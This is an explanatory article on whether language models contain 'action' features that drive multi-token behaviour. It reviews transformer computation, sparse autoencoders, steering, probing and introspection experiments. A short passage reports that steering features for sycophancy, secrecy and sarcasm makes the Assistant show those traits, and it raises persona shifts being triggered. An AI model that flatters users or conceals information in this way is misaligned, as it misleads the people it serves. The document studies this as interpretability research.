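# High-level action features in language models

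## How a language model produces text and what its features are

A high-level action feature is a proposed kind of component inside a language model. It is a neuron, or a direction in the model's internal activity, that causes a recognisable behaviour spanning several words of output. Interpretability researchers usually describe the components they find as representations of the input, such as a component that is active wherever the text is in French. In July 2023 Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, of the AI company Anthropic, asked whether models also have components that work like actions. Their question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. A language model's architecture limits how any internal activity could govern more than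 one word, so this section first explains how a model computes.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. Many common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into two or more, sometimes in odd places. The model studied in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) has a special token that acts like a caps-lock key, so it could finish an acronym with the capitals DAG by writing one lower-case token, "dag".

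In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model splits the sentence into tokens, runs its layers over them, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It converts these scores into probabilities. A sampling step then either draws one token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one, which in this case is "Austin". That token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to score what could follow "Austin". The most probable next token might be a full stop. This loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of its output or reaches a length limit. Each run adds one token rather than a whole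 phrase or sentence, so a page of text takes several hundred runs.

### Inside a single turn

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

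The stream at each position begins as an embedding, a vector that the model has learned for the token standing there. Each layer then makes two additions, the first from attention and the second from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h_next enters the layer above. Leaving aside a rescaling step, normalisation, the vector that comes out of the last layer is the embedding plus everything that every layer added on the way up. Whatever one layer adds stays available to the layers above it unless one of them cancels it.

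The embedding of "is", the last word of the Dallas sentence, contains no information about Dallas, so that information has to come from earlier positions through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and takes its dot product with a key vector at every position up to and including the current one. It converts the results into weights that add up to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values. The head then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. Because a head never uses later positions, information moves only forward through the text.

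MLP layers move nothing between positions. They work on one residual vector at a time, through units that researchers call neurons, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Writing r for the vector that the layer reads, a single neuron adds

w_out × Act(w_in · r)

to the stream. The input vector w_in determines what the neuron responds to, since the dot product w_in · r is large when r points in a similar direction. Act is a nonlinear function, in the simplest case one that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a poor match leaves the neuron silent. The output vector w_out stays fixed once training is over. The context therefore controls how much of w_out the neuron adds, and has no influence on which vector it adds. Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated variant in which a second input vector multiplies the result. The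 activation can then be negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of w_out.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U × r_final

Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with r_final. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Since r_final is a sum that includes the original embedding and every neuron's output vector, each of these contributes separately to every score. A neuron's contribution is called its direct logit effect. Elhage and colleagues note that the path straight from embedding to unembedding often seems to help with stock pairs, such as "Barack" followed by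 "Obama".

In this design, a position can affect later ones only through attention or through the token it causes the model to write. When "Austin" is added to the text, its position starts from the embedding of "Austin" and inherits nothing directly from the residual stream at "is". Real systems store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but this does not add another way for a position to affect later ones.

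The two routes also differ in which computations they can pass on and how much information they carry. Attention in a given layer reads the residual stream at earlier positions as it was at the start of that layer, so no attention head can read what a position computes in its last MLP layer. That computation can influence the rest of the text only by changing which token the model writes. The token is a single choice from the vocabulary, so it carries much less information than the residual stream, which holds thousands of numbers at each position.

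### Neurons, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, that has one interpretable meaning or function. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but the passages that activated a given neuron often had nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the explanation of polysemantic neurons that then guided most of the field. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but when d is large it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use such directions to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features would interfere slightly, but this does little harm if few are active at once. Each neuron would then take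 part in many unrelated features and look polysemantic when examined on its own. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the underlying directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation vector h from the language model and computes a much longer vector z, then rebuilds h from z:

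z = σ(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z

where σ is again a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises the total activity in z, so that only a few entries are active for any one token. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and its column in W_dec is the feature's direction. To name it, a researcher (nowadays often a language model) reads the passages where the entry is most active and looks for what they share.

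A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore approximate the layer's computation, while an autoencoder's features only break down the result. Ameisen and colleagues trained a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. On a smaller 18-layer model, replacing all the MLP layers with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test kept only cases that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

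Sparse dictionaries, a term that covers both methods, have faults that affect any claim about a particular feature. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining an autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A feature can also fail to activate where it should. For example, one that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. It is safer to treat a dictionary as one workable way of dividing up the activations than as a list of the model's true parts.

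In 2026 some researchers returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation, and estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Across their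 samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

It is less clear how few neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 open models and found that the share of neurons needed varied. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5 percent, but in absolute numbers the largest needed about twenty times as many. So a single neuron can be readable even when the computation around it involves many others. Researchers still use both neurons and dictionary features, and evidence about action-like features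 comes from both.

### Steering, ablation and probing

A feature's name is a guess about its role, which researchers can test by changing the feature's activity, mainly in two ways. In steering, they increase the activity, usually by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, and see how the output changes. In ablation, they remove the activity and see what disappears from the output.

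Lindsey and colleagues used both kinds of interference on the Dallas sentence. They had found a group of Texas features that appeared to link "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features by pushing them below zero, a stronger intervention than ablation, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated a group for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced the capital of California.

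Both methods can mislead. An ablation may change nothing only because other components do the same work. Steering strongly enough may produce an effect that the direction does not have in normal use. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, so a direction that produces a behaviour at one strength does not necessarily represent that behaviour in general.

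Probing reads a model's activations without changing them. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe's training doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations.

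The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses can be large. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance, so the layer often contained the right answer even though the model gave a wrong one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3 14B. The broader category a word belongs to was often reasonably easy to decode, but the directions that revealed it only weakly controlled the model's predictions. Even a probe that detects something the model uses may point to the wrong features. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the autoencoder features most closely aligned with a truth probe changed the model's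 true-or-false answers only about a third as often as ablating features chosen partly by how active they were.

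## The hypothesis of high-level action features

Olah and Jermyn posed their question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a collection of short research notes. Their note lists things inside language models worth investigating for safety reasons. They use "feature" broadly, for properties of the input, intermediate pieces of knowledge, and actions or outputs. They compare action features to motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract.

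In a five-sentence passage headed "High-Level Actions", Olah and Jermyn note that features are usually seen as representing the input or inferences drawn from it. But a language model also produces long sequences of tokens, so it might have features that are more like actions. Researchers had already seen neurons at the end of the model perform very simple actions, such as completing a multi-token word. Since models have features for abstract properties of the input, Olah and Jermyn ask whether models also have features for abstract actions, which would trigger behaviour lasting several tokens.

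The proposal includes no experiment on this hypothesis and phrases its main claim as a question. Anthropic's introduction to the collection asks readers to treat its contents like preliminary ideas that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The comparison with motor neurons also fits the word-completing neurons better than the proposed features. A motor neuron drives fibres in a single muscle, while the proposed features would have to do something closer to coordinating the many muscles needed to stand up, in the right order.

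Olah and Jermyn thought such features would be of little safety interest in isolation. A feature that makes a model apologise or begin a list is harmless. They included the idea because it connects to other items on their list. Under planning, they ask how a model that has actions would coordinate a series of them, and whether it reasons about how to achieve an outcome, which they consider central to many safety questions. Under social reasoning, they include social actions, such as trying to make the user feel a certain emotion. The link to personas, the characters a model can write as, is looser, because they don't call a change of persona an action, though a feature that caused one would resemble an action feature. They ask what triggers such a change, and worry that something could trigger one in a model whose training was meant to hold it to a single character.

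### The argument from symmetry

The passage contains an argument by analogy, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models have features for abstract properties of the input, as well as for particular tokens.
2. On the output side, some late neurons perform simple actions, such as completing a word.
3. So models may also have features for abstract actions that cover several tokens of output.

There is good evidence for the first premise, such as the Texas features in the Dallas example, where the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

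The second premise is true in a narrow sense. Some neurons complete words, but each one directly affects only the scores for the next token. Calling this an action means that the neuron is easier to describe by its output than by what activates it. That observation is useful, but these neurons are not examples of units that govern more than the next token.

The conclusion depends on how alike the two sides are. "High-level" has two meanings here, and a feature can fit one without fitting the other. The first is abstraction over wordings. An apology can begin with "I'm sorry", "My apologies" or "Unfortunately", and a single feature could raise the scores of all these openings in one run of the model. The second is extension over time. The whole apology may take twenty tokens, and the model needs a separate run for each.

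On the input side, both kinds of abstraction are possible within one run, because attention heads at a single position can gather information from hundreds of earlier tokens. The architecture has no equivalent mechanism for output, since a position can affect later ones only through attention or the token it produced. A model could also produce a complete apology without a feature that represents the whole action. Once the words "I'm sorry" are in the text, each later run could detect from the text alone that an apology is under way, and the original feature would have chosen only the opening. The analogy between input and output therefore justifies looking for action features, but it is only weak evidence that they exist.

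### Four tests for an action feature

A researcher who suspects that a particular feature causes a recognisable behaviour spanning several output tokens, as the definition requires, can check four things:

1. The feature is active before the behaviour begins.
2. Its activity causes the behaviour, so that steering brings the behaviour about and ablation removes or changes it.
3. The effect covers several tokens.
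4. The feature is not merely a response to text that is already present.

Experiments can easily misjudge how long a feature's effect lasts. If a researcher steers at every position, even a feature that affects only the next token will influence every token in turn, and the result will look like one extended behaviour. A fairer experiment changes the feature only at one or two positions before the behaviour starts. Ablation can hide a lasting effect, because removing the feature at one position may change nothing if later positions compute it again.

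The requirement about text already present also needs careful interpretation, because everything a model computes depends on the text before it. A feature meets the requirement if it tracks the coming behaviour rather than a mention of that behaviour. If a user writes "help me say sorry to my sister", a feature for apologies may be active only because the request is about one. Better evidence would come from prompts that lead to an apology without mentioning it, such as a complaint about a broken delivery, together with prompts that mention an apology but lead to something else.

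*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets similar conditions for features that plan a particular word. The feature has to encode a later token, and changing it at an earlier position has to affect that token or the words leading up to it. A feature that can change the word only from the position immediately before it doesn't qualify. If the word already appears in the prompt, the classification is "can't say", because the feature may only be attending to the prompt. The tests for an action are harder to apply, because an action such as an apology has no fixed wording and somebody has to judge whether it has occurred. They also don't settle whether lasting tendencies such as a formal tone count as actions, since these can affect many tokens but, unlike an apology, are never finished.

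In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some features in some models pass all four tests. The strong form adds that these features are a distinct kind, separate from the features that represent the input. Olah and Jermyn's suggestion that some features may be "more like 'actions'" requires only the weak form, but their grouping of features into inputs, intermediate knowledge and actions is closer to the strong form.

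The weak claim could be true even if the strong one is false. Suppose the feature that makes a model apologise is also active whenever the model reads somebody else's apology. It would pass the tests in some contexts and act as an ordinary input feature in others. If action features were a distinct kind, someone monitoring a model could watch them to see what it was about to do. But activity in this apology feature could mean either that the model was about to apologise or that it had just read an apology.

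### Training on the next token

One objection is that nothing in training would lead a model to develop such features. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss at that position does not measure how well the model predicts the token after next, or a longer passage such as a whole apology.

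The reply is that the loss at a later position also trains the computation at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set this out by imagining that the model has a separate copy of its weights at each position. Write θ_i for the copy at position i and ℓ_j for the loss at position j. The copies are in fact identical, so the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is a sum over pairs of positions:

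∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i reward each position for predicting its own next token, and those with j > i reward it for computing things that help later predictions. In pretraining, a position can affect later predictions only through attention, because the text is fixed in advance and the model's predictions don't change its later inputs. No attention head receives the output of the last MLP layer, so the j > i terms don't reward neurons in that layer.

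Even if training rewards models for preparing for future tokens, they may not learn to do so. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why a model's activity might contain information about future tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help later. In breadcrumbs, the features that are best for the current prediction also happen to help later. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position could not change the computation at earlier ones.

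The first experiment used an artificial task in which the target was sometimes the sum of ten sine values, each calculated from an earlier number in the sequence. A small transformer could do this only by calculating each sine when the number arrived and storing it. When the target was always the sum, the model with ordinary training had an error of 0.0074, while the myopic model had an error of 1.26, the same as answering zero every time. When the target was the sum only one time in a hundred, the model with ordinary training still had a much lower error, 0.096 compared with 1.10, after scaling for how rarely the sum came up. In that version, about nine out of ten stored values were never needed.

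The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

Action features are compatible even with the breadcrumbs explanation. A model can better choose the first word of a reply to a complaint if it represents whether an apology or a question is about to follow, so training on the next token alone could produce such a representation. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakens the objection further, because developers often use it to reward complete responses. Still, a feature for a coming behaviour may have developed only to help choose the first word, so a separate test is needed to measure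 how long its effect lasts.

### Forecasting and acting

A second objection is that models do represent upcoming text, but that these representations have nothing to do with action. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Similarly, during pretraining, a model predicts text that people have already written, and its output does not affect what comes next.

Suppose a model has a feature that is active when an apology is coming. The model reads an old email from a shop manager that begins, "Thank you for telling us that your order arrived broken." At the full stop, the feature becomes active and raises the score of "We". The email continues, "We are very sorry". The feature helped the model predict the next word, but it didn't cause the apology, which the manager had written long before.

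In another hypothetical case, the same model answers customers for the shop, and its own reply begins with the same sentence. The feature again becomes active at the full stop and raises the same score. This time the sampler draws "We" and adds it to the text, and the reply goes on to apologise. If a researcher had removed the feature's activity, the reply might have asked for the order number instead.

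The feature did the same thing in both cases, but only in the second did the model's output become part of the text. When a sampler turns a forecast into text, the forecast is one of the causes of that text, so the objection does not refute the weak claim. It is more serious for the strong claim. If the same feature can forecast another author's apology and cause the model's own, then whether it counts as an action depends on how it is used at that moment, and action features may not be a separate kind of feature.

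Some evidence suggests that models do share features in this way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant, the character whose replies a chat user reads, as for other characters in its training text. They point to autoencoder features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. Each feature is strongly active on text in which humans show the trait, and adding it to the model's activity makes the Assistant show the trait too. These traits are closer to lasting tendencies than to actions, so the features are evidence of sharing but not examples of what Olah and Jermyn had in mind.

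### Asking a model whether it meant a word

A model could share its features between reading and writing and still keep some record of what it had been about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) looked for such a record in several of Anthropic's Claude models. In one experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with a random word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

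Claude Opus 4.1 could have answered that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the conversation and judging that the word was an unlikely reply. Or it could have drawn on its activity from before the reply, when it was predicting some other word. To test which it was, Lindsey kept the text the same but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the original sentence. The model then tended to answer that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

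The experiment covered 50 random pairs of sentence and word and had two controls. In one, the added vector stood for an unrelated word. Lindsey measured the drop in "accident" answers against either this control or trials with no added vector, whichever had fewer such answers, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the drop. In the other, the vector for the right word was added only after the prefilled reply, during the question about intention, and there was no similar drop. The effect was largest when the vector was added slightly past the middle of the model's layers. It was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared to some degree in many of the other Claude models.

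Lindsey calls the earlier prediction the model's "intention" and suggests that attention heads compare it with the word that appears. This is still a guess, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that the original study did not investigate the mechanisms behind any of its results.

Later criticism has mostly concerned a different experiment from the same study, in which Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept on about 20 percent of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a replication in open models whose results depended heavily on the prompt, although some evidence of introspection remained after the controls. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding information about introspection to the prompt lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, while similar information helped Qwen-32B. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises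 the possibility that models only react to something irregular and report it, without representing their own state. This objection applies less to the prefilling result, which depended on which word the vector stood for.

A harder problem for the action hypothesis is that it is unclear what the vector for "bread" represented. Lindsey obtained it by recording the model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracting the average activity for other words. The model had just read the word and was about to write about it, so the vector could reflect either. Injecting it may therefore have created a false intention to say "bread", or it may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, in which case "bread" would be a reasonable reply. The study also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model could do that and still associate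 the sentence with bread. And since the reply was a single word, the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps any record of a longer behaviour it was about to begin.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looks at the topic of a whole answer rather than single words. It argues that post-training turns a passive predictor into something closer to an agent that recognises its own output. Five post-trained models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model predicted the next token most confidently when reading its own answers. A Llama model that had only been pretrained was not more confident on text that its post-trained version had written. This suggests that post-trained models treat their own text differently, though they may do so by recognising a familiar style.

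For the experiment on intentions, G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across repeated samples, the post-trained model chose the same few topics far more often than the pretrained model did. G. and Lindsey then prefilled the post-trained model's answer with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", and asked it afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer. Across the five subject areas tested, the model gave probabilities of 56 to 99 percent that its answer had been prefilled.

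They next replaced the keys and values stored at the positions of the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1 percent in four areas and to 16 percent in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, so the model must have been reading from the earlier positions when it judged the answer. G. and Lindsey conclude that those positions store the model's intended topic. But the replacement keys and values came from a prompt that contains the word "haggis", so they may have carried what the user had asked for. An answer about haggis looks natural after a request for one, whatever the model had been about to write. A better test of whether the model stores an intention would swap keys and values between two open requests that lead it to different foods without naming either.

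## Features that represent the input and features that drive the output

Like the vector for "bread", a feature can be ambiguous between reading and writing, because every feature has an input side and an output side. Something in the text activates the feature, which then changes what later layers compute and so what the model writes.

A neuron's input and output sides are the vectors w_in and w_out. For a sparse autoencoder feature, they are its row of the encoder matrix W_enc and its column of the decoder matrix W_dec. Researchers usually identify a feature with its decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as the pair of vectors, because either one can have a clear meaning when the other doesn't.

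The two vectors can also have different meanings. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that is active on text about trucks and raises the scores of tokens such as "load", "freight" and "sleeper". A reader would call it a truck feature after seeing only the activating passages, but would probably say it was about freight transport after seeing only the promoted tokens.

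"Input feature" and "action feature" are therefore best understood as names for roles. A feature has an input role when its activity carries information about the text to later layers, and an output role when its activity makes certain outputs more likely. One feature can have both roles, and the balance between them can vary between prompts. The strong form of the action hypothesis requires features whose output role dominates whenever they are active.

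### The direct logit effect

The quickest way to examine a feature's output side is to multiply its output vector by the unembedding matrix:

d = W_U × w_out

The result, d, has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. When the feature's activity is a, its direct logit effect is to add a × d to the token scores, ignoring normalisation. Researchers usually list the tokens with the highest entries in d and look for what they have in common. This calculation needs no prompts, and the order of the list never changes because the context affects only a.

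The direct logit effect covers only the next token. Suppose a feature is active only at position 12. It adds its output vector to the residual stream there, and the unembedding matrix converts that stream into scores for token 13. The scores for token 14 come from the stream at position 13, where the feature has added nothing directly. If this feature started a twenty-token apology, its direct logit effect could show that it raises the scores of openings such as "Unfortunately", but not how it affects the other nineteen tokens.

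A feature's direct logit effect is only part of its influence, even on the next token. Later MLP layers may strengthen what the feature added, cancel it or turn it into something else, and it may also affect which positions later attention heads read from. The direct logit effect is a fairly good summary for a feature near the end of the model, where few layers remain, as it is for the neurons that complete words. It can be a poor summary for a feature in the middle of the model.

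Liu and Deng show that a list of the tokens a feature promotes can leave out much of what the feature does. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. The product with the query matrix predicts how the feature changes attention from its own position, and the product with the key matrix predicts how it changes attention to that position from later ones. They then removed the features with the most sharply focused predicted effects and compared each with a similar feature active at the same position. For features chosen by their queries, the median change in attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for the comparison features, depending on the model, layer and settings. For features chosen by their keys, it was 9 to 37 times as large. Such a feature can have a precise function without promoting any recognisable group of tokens.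 A change to a key also affects later positions, so a feature can influence more than the next token this way.

The same study compared lists of tokens for the input and output sides. Liu and Deng built the output list from the direct logit effect. They built the input list by multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix, which shows which tokens would tend to activate the feature. They counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominated the scores.

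In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent output list, but more than half did in the last layer. Coherent input lists were common at the start of the model and almost absent after the first third. The exact shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the overall pattern held when they varied them. In Gemma 2, both kinds of list were coherent more often at the start and end of the model than in the middle, because the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding and its encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned.

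### Describing each side separately

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions based on activating passages also predict what a feature does to the output. One example feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Describing only its input or only its output is inadequate, but the two descriptions together suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

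Two proposed methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, describe a feature by its effect on the output. VocabProj gives a language model the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises and lowers most. TokenChange fixes the feature at a high value while the model being studied runs on 32 short prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the feature's effects through later layers.

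Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each description twice. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activity was higher on the sentences meant to activate it. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued three open-ended prompts, and did the same for two randomly chosen features. Another language model had to pick the set of continuations that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

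Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied these tests to about 12,000 features and neurons from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, while output-based descriptions did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 points. Combining all three methods usually gave the best results on both tests. They acknowledge that the output test is noisy, but the pattern was consistent across models.

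They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 percent of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23 percent the output description named a broader concept, and in another 23 percent the two covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. The remaining 13 percent had no clear connection.

Knowing how a feature affects the output can help to find the inputs that activate it. Some dictionary features seem dead because no passage in the researchers' sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 such features in Gemma, using the tokens and descriptions from their output-based methods. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features in residual-stream autoencoders, but only 9.1 percent of those in MLP autoencoders.

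### Input scores and output scores

Descriptions don't say how strongly a feature plays either role. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, where SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, assigned each feature two numbers. Both start from a list L of the twenty tokens that the feature's direct logit effect favours most. For the input score, they took sentences that strongly activate the feature, collected the most active token in each as a set T, and calculated the share of T that also appears in L:

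S_in = |{t in T : t is in L}| / |T|

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then found the highest-ranked token from L among the model's predictions. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they calculated

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P_steered − P_original

A high output score means that amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce one of the tokens that the direct logit effect predicts.

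Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

Two features from the 2B model show the difference. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering this feature seems to have changed what the model treated as already written, and the vector for "bread" may have worked the same way. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a moderate strength changed what the model wrote next, producing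 text about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The scores are less informative about abstract features. Features in the middle layers often scored low on both, but they may still affect the output. Both scores depend on L, so a feature that acts mainly through later layers can score low even if its effect on the output is large. The result for "hair" doesn't show a lasting effect, because Arad and colleagues were steering the feature while the model wrote the sentence.

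In one large test, choosing features by their output score improved steering. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rates whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues used it to test the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the average rating rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, gains of 86 and 21 percent. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower ratings that the benchmark's creators had reported.

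Liu, Li and colleagues later compared this output-score filter with their own method on Gemma 2 2B, measuring steering performance across different shares of features kept. Their method did 30.5 percent better than the filter and 23.2 percent better than using no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter was slightly worse than no filter on this model, so its success on the 9B model may not carry over to other models.

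### Interpreting the link between the two sides

DAFI, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues, is an AI agent that investigates one feature at a time. It describes what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It can steer the feature in passages where the feature is normally active, by default at the token where its activity is highest. This is closer to ordinary use than amplifying the feature after a neutral phrase. The agent checks its descriptions against the results and revises them for up to ten rounds.

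In a sample of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed their tests. Liu, Li and colleagues sorted these 215 with a language model's help and reviewed the results themselves. The input and output concepts were the same for 29.3 percent and different but related for 63.7 percent. One feature in the related group is active on tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7 percent had no established connection between input and output. One of these is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

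The share of features with matching input and output sides is lower than the 41 percent that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found by hand, though the two teams used different samples and definitions. In both studies, a label based only on activating passages would often miss part of what a feature does. Both studies also left out features whose descriptions failed the tests, so neither gives a figure for all the features in a dictionary.

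A feature whose input and output sides differ is not necessarily an action feature. One feature in the sample is active on text about eligibility for programmes and promotes "apply" and "file". Liu, Li and colleagues summarise it as eligibility cues prompting application actions, but these are the actions of the person the text is about. The feature still affects the model by making certain words more likely, just as the tourism feature makes "Malibu" more likely.

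### When the same feature has different effects

Arithmetic shows how one feature's role in producing the output can vary. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas example also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model uses a feature that is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature activates others that represent a sum ending in 5, and those help produce the answer 95.

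The same feature is active in text that contains no plus sign. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but its indirect effect, through later features for the sum, was strong enough to change the year. Measuring only the direct effect on the logits would therefore have understated the feature's importance.

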